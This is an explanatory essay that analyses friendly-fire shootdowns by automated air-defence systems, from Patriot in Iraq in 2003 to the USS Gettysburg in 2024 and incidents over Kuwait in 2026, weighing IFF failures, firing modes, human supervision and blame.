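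No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that commanders had sent the batteries to stop ballistic missiles, with no air defence role, but had allowed them to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The crews thought they were firing at missiles, so a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved either plane.

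### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02:48, just after the pilot began to descend, a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members instantly. The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

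The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply, and the crew fired. The board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot, its crew or its rules.

Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

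The classification also determined which rules of engagement applied. A battery with no air defence role could still fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, so the crew had authority to fire only because the software had misclassified the aircraft. The crew complied with the rules, but the board listed the rules as another factor because they did not protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

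The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms.

The news agency UPI (2003) described a 1995 paper that simulated friendly and hostile aircraft within range of a Patriot. Friendly aircraft strayed from their assigned paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds after acquiring a target reduced the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft by 86 per cent without letting more hostile aircraft through. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not simply have applied this rule, because the system had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and waiting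 60 seconds would have used up all the time they believed they had.

The board's next factor was "autonomous Patriot battery operation", meaning that the battery had poor contact with its headquarters, not that the computer had fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had its own voice and data links. The crew therefore lacked the wider air picture, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

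The word "autonomous" is harder to interpret in an Army briefing on lessons from the war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the briefing's advice that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". The article treats this as advice against automatic mode, but in air defence it could equally mean keeping batteries connected to their headquarters.

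The Tornado's IFF had also failed. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure, and investigators discovered that some such failures might produce no warning in the cockpit. Aircrew had a procedure for IFF failure but could follow it only if they knew about the failure, and the board considered the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

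At the battery, the Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board suspected that poor communications had made the codes hard to obtain, and concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. If the board was right about the power supply, I doubt the missing codes made much difference, because a failure that disabled Mode 4 could easily have disabled Mode 1 too.

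The last factor was the Tornado's return route. The aircraft followed the published speeds and heights, but the procedures did not take into account where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The board found that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, accidentally or deliberately. Early press reports had suggested that the airmen missed a safe zone or failed to switch the IFF on.

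US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. But transponders fail often enough that an air defence system has to cope with friendly aircraft that do not reply, and the board's other findings explain why Patriot failed to do so.

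### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The day before, another Patriot battery had mistaken a jet for an anti-radiation missile.

It is less clear why the radar locked on. UPI, citing The Washington Post, reported that the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the battery in an automatic firing mode. Government Executive gave a similar account and added that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as a foe. The lack of casualties could be explained by the crew having taken cover, by the radar standing some distance from the rest of the battery, as an unnamed defence official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), or by both.

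If the press accounts are right, nobody was in a position to supervise the system, so on-the-loop control had lapsed without anyone changing the mode. The battery did not launch, and it has not been established that it was about to, but the pilot had no safe way to find out. The Defense Science Board said the battery appeared to be an enemy one, and Coyle told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing".

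### How an order to get ready fired two missiles

After the loss of the Tornado, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, said the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement. Dobb assured British aircrews that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", UPI reported. One precaution, according to Hawley, was to put the launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track before a battery could fire. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, so the effect of taking a launcher off standby depended on a setting that the precaution had left unchanged:

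| Firing mode | Launcher on standby | Launcher brought to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | An operator must still order the shot |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires if a track already meets its criteria |

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from a mission to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala, Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced on Baghdad. Before the war, intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical missiles. The most likely sequence is as follows:

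1. One battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile, and the staff at battalion headquarters also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected a missile too, and its crew concluded that they and the troops they were defending were the target.
3. The two reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to the Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).
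4. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare for a shot.
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired two interceptors.
6. Near the expected target, the interceptors switched on their own seekers. There was no ballistic missile, but there was an F/A-18, and they homed on it.

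The Patriot tactical director gave an order that meant "fire" if the batteries were in automatic mode and "prepare" if they were not, and the mode was set at the batteries. The director either did not know they were in automatic mode or did not remember that the order would make them fire. In the Aegis demonstration described earlier, turning a key from red to green had the same effect, but the officer turning it understood that it would launch missiles.

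### What was behind the false track?

Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Army's history of the campaign was more cautious, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. It said the battlefield was so crowded with electronic equipment that signals interfered with one another, and that this could have contributed to the shootdown.

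Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, proposed in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that because batteries were operating close together, one could pick up another's radar signals. Its computer might then calculate a target that did not exist and match it to a real aircraft nearby. This hypothesis would explain why two batteries agreed. If the same interference affected both radars, their reports were not independent, and headquarters was wrong to treat one as confirming the other.

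The accounts differ on whether the track followed White's aircraft. Central Command's summary says operators mistook an F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, also wrote that the aircraft was misclassified. By 2017, Hawley was describing a track that matched no real object and an aircraft that was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

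*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, reported that operators could press a tab to see whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could check. The track's speed would probably have exposed the mistake if the track was following the F/A-18, but it might have looked right for a missile if interference had created the track.

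According to Riggs's sources, another crew, about 100 miles to the south, had time to check its target. Its system reclassified the other F/A-18, flown by White's squadron commander, from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. The crew received orders to launch, but its officers examined the flight data first and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held back.

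These details come from unnamed Army sources, but Riggs had also seen false tracks while embedded with the same battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, soldiers were watching what appeared to be an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, and the battalion's soldiers struggled to work out how to tell them from real ones.

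A battery in Jordan had seen similar false tracks before the war. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) confirms that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about such anomalies. Pilots did not hear about them either. Riggs also reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working on the night of the shootdown, which made the event nearly impossible to reconstruct. The Army had also lacked recordings from its own batteries in 1991.

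### Which shots were automatic?

The Ministry of Defence states that the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado and had a minute to decide whether to engage. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also describes American troops acting on a recommendation. Both descriptions suggest semi-automatic firing. But Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board called Patriot's operation in the war "largely automatic". These accounts are compatible if the computer detected and classified the Tornado and proposed the shot, and a person then ordered it. It is well established that a person decided to fire, but the exact console setting remains uncertain.

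Soon after the F/A-18 was shot down, UPI raised the possibility that the battery had been in automatic mode with nobody at the controls. Later accounts support the claim about automatic mode but place operators at their consoles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary as saying that headquarters ordered the battery "to launch status", that two missiles were launched, and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. It does not specify the violation.

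The Washington Post paraphrased the same summary as an order to launch two missiles, while the AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft, Killing Pilot* describes an operator firing them. I give more weight to Hawley and Riggs. Hawley read documents from the official inquiries while assessing the incidents for the Army, and Riggs's sources had described an automated launch more than a decade before Hawley's later account. Central Command's wording is consistent with their version. For the F-16, the only evidence of automatic mode is press reports, which official statements neither confirm nor rule out.

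In both shootdowns, the missile would not have launched unless a person had acted, so both launches would have satisfied a rule that a human must act before each one. The crew that shot down the Tornado meant to fire but was wrong about the target, while the tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not mean to fire yet.

### What the Defense Science Board found

In August 2003, the Defense Science Board set up a task force on Patriot's performance. It published a summary of its findings, but the full report is classified. The task force found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

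Exercises had shown the risk of friendly fire for 15 years. In Green Flag, a 1988 exercise, organisers simulated jamming of IFF and radio. When fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired" on friendly aircraft half the time, according to a thesis cited by UPI. With IFF working, the figure fell to 6 per cent. According to the Army briefing in Government Executive, transponders became overloaded with queries and too few aircraft were being positively identified.

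Better IFF would more likely have helped the Tornado than White's F/A-18. There is no public evidence that his transponder failed, and his father, Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, pointed out that the squadron commander's aircraft would also have had one. The Patriot crew also had less reason to rely on an IFF query because they believed they were facing a ballistic missile.

The task force's second concern was the shared air picture. People assumed that Patriot, Aegis and AWACS radar aircraft routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks, but the necessary links and software were "simply not there". A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its closest link, to its battalion headquarters, sometimes weak. This description fits the battery that shot down the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, though, the batteries and headquarters were connected well enough to reinforce each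 other's mistake. They needed a report from a source without the same fault, such as an AWACS crew following the two Navy jets home.

Finally, the task force criticised Patriot's software, displays and operating philosophy. The system was largely automatic and operators had learned to trust it, an approach that would be necessary in a heavy missile attack. In the war, however, Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The task force put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, although its figures give about 4,600 to 1. It recommended more operator control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

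### Two mistakes out of how many?

The same two shootdowns can seem either very rare or alarmingly common:

2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent of coalition sorties

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent of US Patriot engagements

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. The first figure, about one in 20,500, is closer to what a pilot would want to know before taking off. The second, which Hawley used, is more relevant to a crew about to fire. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries were against friendly aircraft.

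Neither figure is a good measure of how often Patriot misclassifies aircraft. Some sorties never came within range of a battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the chance of a fatal mistake in any one observation was much lower than 0.005 per cent. But these figures include only mistakes that led to shootdowns, so they leave out the F-16, the squadron commander's F/A-18 and the false tracks that crews recognised in time.

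The 18 per cent figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. With the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2 per cent if Patriot had engaged 90 real missiles, and 100 per cent if Iraq had fired none. The figure is also uncertain because there were only 11 engagements. If each had the same independent probability of being a mistake, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that probability would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because interference or a shared software fault can cause several mistakes together.

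The calculation shows how reliable an automatic system has to be when there are few enemy targets. If the Army wanted no more than 1 per cent of engagements to be against friendly aircraft, then with nine real missiles to engage, Patriot could make an average of only 0.09 mistakes in 41,000 sorties, or one in about 450,000. It would have had to be 22 times safer per sortie than it was.

### The missiles Patriot did stop

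Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused casualties or damage. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine as destroyed. Riggs reported that commanders credited the first interception, on 20 March, with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at an assembly area in Kuwait.

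Some critics wanted proof of the new claims because the Army had greatly overstated Patriot's success in 1991. Postol told the Los Angeles Times that the only way to accept them was to see the data. The Defense Science Board's judgement is more persuasive than the early announcements because the Board relied on observations from other sensors for the eight successes it counted as definite. The Board also acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had.

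Patriot's record of nine out of nine counts only the missiles it engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Army history summarised by the Arms Control Association. Of the 14 that Patriot did not engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The history gave no official explanation for the remaining nine, although it implied that at least three were heading for places that did not need defending. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles, which fly low and can resemble aircraft.

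Patriot's successes are still a strong argument against switching the automation off. Crews had about 90 seconds to detect and engage an Iraqi FROG-7 rocket. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile. The restriction was never tested in that war, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas.

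### The dispute over blame

Central Command punished nobody for either shootdown. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" over the F/A-18, even though investigators had found a breach of procedure. But Hawley writes that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director, because it found there was enough evidence after launch to stop the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called it an obvious example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

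The timing supports Hawley. Patriot operators can order a missile to destroy itself in flight, but White died six seconds after radioing that two missiles were in the air, according to UPI, or less than ten seconds after, according to NBC News. In roughly that time, the director would have had to realise that the order had caused a launch, doubt that the missile two batteries had reported was real, and get the interceptors destroyed. The breach of procedure before launch seems to me a fairer criticism, though the commanders' precaution worked only if the director remembered which mode the batteries were in.

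Coyle told MIT Technology Review that Patriot's main weakness was its software. Postol also suspected the interceptors' homing, because they had locked on to aircraft flying very different paths from their supposed targets. A Raytheon spokesman replied by quoting the Defense Science Board's finding that two of the main problems, identification and the shared air picture, went beyond Patriot. The quotation was accurate but left out the panel's third finding, about Patriot's own software and displays.

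CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, lists the F/A-18 shootdown as an example of fallible human judgement. That is a fair description of the launch order, but it leaves out the false track that prompted it. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) examines the Tornado case by looking for unsafe interactions between people, equipment and organisations instead of somebody to blame. This approach suits the British findings better, because the classification software applied its criteria, the crew followed their rules, and the airmen flew as instructed. The only part known to have broken was probably a power supply.

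Dennis White told Riggs that his complaint was with the Army, which had not warned the Navy and Air Force that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. He did not hold the soldiers responsible for his son's death. In 2007 Nathan White's widow sued Raytheon, according to a Reuters report listed by the AI Incident Database.

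## What went wrong aboard USS Gettysburg in 2024, and what do other recent errors show?

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its two-person crew ejected, and the second missed the other by about 100 feet. All four aviators survived. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that had been attacking ships in the region for about a year.

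The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025. The fullest accounts of it are Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy redacted this report more heavily than its three others on Truman's deployment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The press accounts do not give the speeds and heights that the crew's consoles showed, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the jets resembled missiles. For Vincennes, those figures came from the ship's tapes.

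### An air defence commander left out of the plan

Gettysburg was the strike group's air defence commander, but it had spent nearly 60 per cent of its time at sea away from Truman. It operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that a shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that the group had rushed through a list of drills and never had time to fix what went badly. Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December.

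Three days later the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg had taken no part in the planning, and some of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it.

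The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, so the group reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, and he called superiors to voice concern. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group spent several hours defending itself. It shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. When the defending jets headed back, observers aboard Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

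### Why the jets looked unknown

The Super Hornets had several ways of showing Gettysburg that they were friendly, and the crew had other evidence to check them against. Almost all of it was in poor condition that night:

| Evidence | Condition before the shots |
|---|---|
| IFF | Recurring faults: the display showed old replies, left out Mode 5 replies or failed to match IFF with CEC |
| Link 16 | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours earlier that evening |
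| The ship's SPY radar | Reduced coverage while the ship's helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| The E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead | Faulty radar |
| The flight plan | Poorly understood aboard the cruiser |
| Voice radio | Some messages unacknowledged; carrier and cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information |

The crew also changed shifts in the combat information centre while the jets were returning. The incoming operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw the jets as unknown contacts and assumed that the equipment would have identified any friendly aircraft.

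An operator who wrongly assumes that the IFF display is reliable can mistake a friendly jet for a missile when no reply appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten friendly jets and one hostile missile are approaching. If the display misses 3 per cent of friendly replies, an average of 0.3 jets will appear silent alongside the missile, so a silent track will be the missile about 77 per cent of the time. If it misses 30 per cent, an average of three jets will appear silent, and the figure falls to 25 per cent. An operator who also believes that all ten jets have landed will conclude that any silent track is hostile. Investigators found both false beliefs aboard Gettysburg.

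Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. The Aviationist gives the same sum but says that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This could be true of the cruiser if "mechanical" excludes software, but the same article lists the E-2D's radar malfunction among the causes.

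### A safeguard that depended on a reply

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings. Eyer relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story, so the account is informed opinion and some of it may be wrong.

According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before launching a missile and blocks the shot if the target replies correctly. At least one operator had received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. During the landing, the ship switched off part of its radar to avoid harming the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking,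 and the report got stuck in the computer.

Eyer blames the command and decision software, which was holding up Mode 5 replies, reports from the electronic warfare operators, and aircraft's own position reports over Link 16. The Navy had delivered the software without telling the crew about these faults. Eyer also writes that CEC was down and that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at the time.

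The investigation later supported parts of this account, including the missing Mode 5 replies, a problem with the Link 16 position reports and the reduced radar coverage. The published extracts do not mention the stuck report or the automatic check before launch. If Eyer is right about the check, it could block a shot only when a reply got through, so a computer that lost the reply would allow the launch. Designers could not fix this by blocking every shot at a track that did not reply, because a real enemy missile never replies either.

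The shared software would also have made the ship's sources of evidence less independent than they seemed. Three independent systems that each lost one friendly report in ten would all fail together only once in a thousand cases, but if one software fault caused all the losses, they could fail together as often as once in ten.

### Who decided to fire?

The first missile left the cruiser at about 23:25 GMT on 21 December, as the first jet approached the carrier to land. The jet's crew saw the launch and thought the ship was shooting at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected. The crew of a second jet saw the explosion, then another missile coming towards them. Their pilot lit the afterburners and told the other officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind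 them. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, does not name the firing mode, and neither do the main press accounts. Investigators wrote of the "decision to shoot" and of the captain's "decision to engage", which suggests that a person approved the shots as they came up. Under Auto-Special, the captain would have made the decision earlier, by activating a rule. What happened with the third jet is also consistent with human approval, although a crew can halt an engagement in automatic mode too. In-the-loop control is the most likely explanation, but the public evidence does not prove it.

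It is also unclear whether anyone tried to abort the second missile. The Washington Times reported that it "deactivated before impact", which could mean that the ship's crew disabled it in flight. But the jet's crew saw it pass behind them and explode in the water, and neither Air Force Times nor TWZ mentions an order to abort.

### The captain's decision

Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. Several pieces of evidence should have shown that the jets were friendly. The investigators also found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense reported that sailors at several levels had missed warning signs or kept their doubts to themselves, and had relied too much on the ship's technology. The crew lacked what the Navy calls "forceful backup",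 which means that subordinates speak up, and persist, when they think a superior is wrong.

Information available somewhere on a ship may never reach its captain. If Eyer's account is right, one operator had seen a friendly reply and another had recognised the jet's radar, but neither stopped the engagement by speaking up. The investigators say Hodges could have known about both the faulty equipment and the crew's weak training, and done something about them. This is a strong criticism of how he prepared the ship, but a weaker one of his choice in the final moments, which the investigators themselves described as constrained by earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control.

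Eyer adds that ships under attack that night were expected to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". This matches the "weapons free" status described earlier, though the published extracts do not confirm it. If Eyer is right, a jet that lost its friendly identification became a permitted target.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times says he had finished a standard two-year tour and notes that the released report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause. The Navy redacted names and punishments, and a senior officer told reporters only that it had taken action "across all the operators involved". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame for not assessing the combined effect of the ship's faulty equipment and the group's limited proficiency.

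### Almost five minutes without an order

The strike group's admiral, or a battle watch captain acting for the admiral, supervised Gettysburg through what the Navy calls command by negation. The cruiser's crew, like a Patriot battery under decentralised control, could act unless overruled.

At 23:25 the group's legal adviser noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly aircraft, on what the display had shown as a cruise missile. A voice on a radio circuit then said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ reported that some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them. Eyer writes that someone aboard the carrier had also broadcast that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through the noise.

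An order after five minutes could not have helped either jet, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch or given the crew time to abort that missile. The remaining minutes still mattered because the crew had targeted a third Super Hornet, and nobody on the carrier could be sure the cruiser would not fire again.

The carrier's staff had the authority to stop the shooting, and at least one of them had noticed the mistake. The public accounts do not explain the delay, but an officer who normally lets subordinates fight without interference may need practice in interrupting them. The group had trained together very little. Afterwards, aircrew were angry enough about the lack of corrective action and accountability that accounts they had shared with squadron mates ended up on social media before the Navy had published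 anything.

### The Red Sea record

The US Navy fired most of its shots in the Red Sea campaign at real threats. On 19 October 2023, the destroyer USS Carney shot down four cruise missiles and 15 drones over about ten hours. US Central Command reported that on 9 January 2024, US and British ships and carrier jets destroyed 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile launched in one attack. By the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the investigation.

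In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said that its ships had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s and 20 of two other types since the fighting began. These figures count launches, so they do not show how many missiles hit. They do allow a rough estimate of how often the ships fired at friendly aircraft:

2 / 220 ≈ 0.9 per cent of missiles fired

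If ships fired two missiles at each real threat, as they often do, the other 218 missiles went to 109 targets, and the two jets made up about 1.8 per cent of engagements. The figure for American Patriot batteries in 2003 was 18 per cent. This does not mean Aegis is ten times safer, because ships in the Red Sea had far more real targets than Patriot had in Iraq. The friendly share also depends on the period chosen. That night, the strike group destroyed four real threats and Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets, so a third of the targets were friendly.

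More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting, and the Navy says the IFF fault was widespread. Yet Gettysburg is the only Navy ship known to have shot down an American jet during the campaign. The software fault was therefore probably not enough on its own to cause the shootdown. Gettysburg's crew also lacked the flight plan and a proper briefing on the faulty equipment, and had little experience of working with Truman's aircraft. It is not publicly known how many other crews came close to the same mistake.

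### A German frigate and a Ukrainian F-16

In late February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. The Hessen does not use Aegis, although it fires some of the same interceptors. According to German accounts at the time, its crew had asked allies whether the drone was theirs, and none had claimed it. The drone belonged to an American operation separate from the frigate's European mission. Business Insider reported that the missiles never reached the drone because the frigate's radar malfunctioned.

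The crew had made the kind of outside check that might have saved the Super Hornets. But such a check can clear a friendly aircraft only if the people who answer know about every friendly aircraft in the area. If they don't, a "no" is worse than no answer, because it makes the crew more confident in a mistake. The drone survived only because of a second fault, so a count of aircraft lost would omit this error.

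The evidence that Patriot shot down a Ukrainian F-16 is much weaker. The jet crashed on 26 August 2024, only weeks after Ukraine received its first F-16s, while defending against a large Russian missile and drone attack. The pilot, Oleksii Mes, died. A member of parliament, Mariana Bezuhla, said that a Patriot battery had shot the jet down because of poor coordination between units. Investigators considered friendly fire alongside pilot error and mechanical failure. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed the air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, four days after the crash, but investigators had not publicly confirmed a cause by then. His dismissal does not show what caused the crash, so a Patriot error is suspected but not established.

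### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command announced that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the fighters down by mistake, but had not said whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. Because Kuwait operates Patriot, it was easy to read the announcement as another case of Patriot shooting down friendly aircraft.

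A day later, people familiar with the incident said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival pointed to a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18, a claim that Binnie (2026) describes as uncorroborated in *Iran conflict 2026*. In June, Iranian pilots, who had an obvious interest in taking credit, said on state television that their low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis.

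The most recent official description, from the Congressional Research Service, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire, a category that does not identify who fired (Valduga, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, September 2026). On present evidence, the incident should not count as a Patriot error. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, its pilot misidentified friendly jets three times in a situation where, according to the former pilot, the normal procedure is to query the other aircraft's transponder and then look at it. If so, taking the automated ground system out of the decision does not remove the risk of misidentification. An American F-16 pilot also had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after another US aircraft targeted the jet by mistake, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

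### The drone that radar missed

An air defence can also fail by not firing. On 1 March 2026, the day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone hit an American outpost at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding dozens. Army investigators identified it as a jet-powered Shahed, a one-way attack drone, and concluded that it had evaded the defences, according to a US official in MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). American radar never detected it, according to the Army report described in Times Republican's *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

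The published accounts do not attribute the miss to Patriot or say which radars covered the port. They do establish that no operator rejected a warning or hesitated over a recommended shot. As at Dhahran in 1991, the crews had no track, so changing the firing mode would not have helped. Better detection might have helped, but a more sensitive radar would also have given its operators more false tracks to fire at.

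The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, and its investigators recommended no discipline. Survivors' accounts often sharply contradicted this, according to ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026). Officers who served at the port told the Associated Press that generals had gone ahead with the deployment knowing that the port lacked drone defences and was increasingly likely to be attacked. If they are right, the most important decision was where to put the soldiers, which commanders made well before the drone took off.

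The two errors in Kuwait may also be connected. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the attack on the port when the F-15Es were shot down the following morning. Nobody has shown that this tension caused the shootdowns, but a force that has just missed a drone has reason to fire sooner at the next unknown aircraft.

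## How well do people supervise automated identification in experiments?

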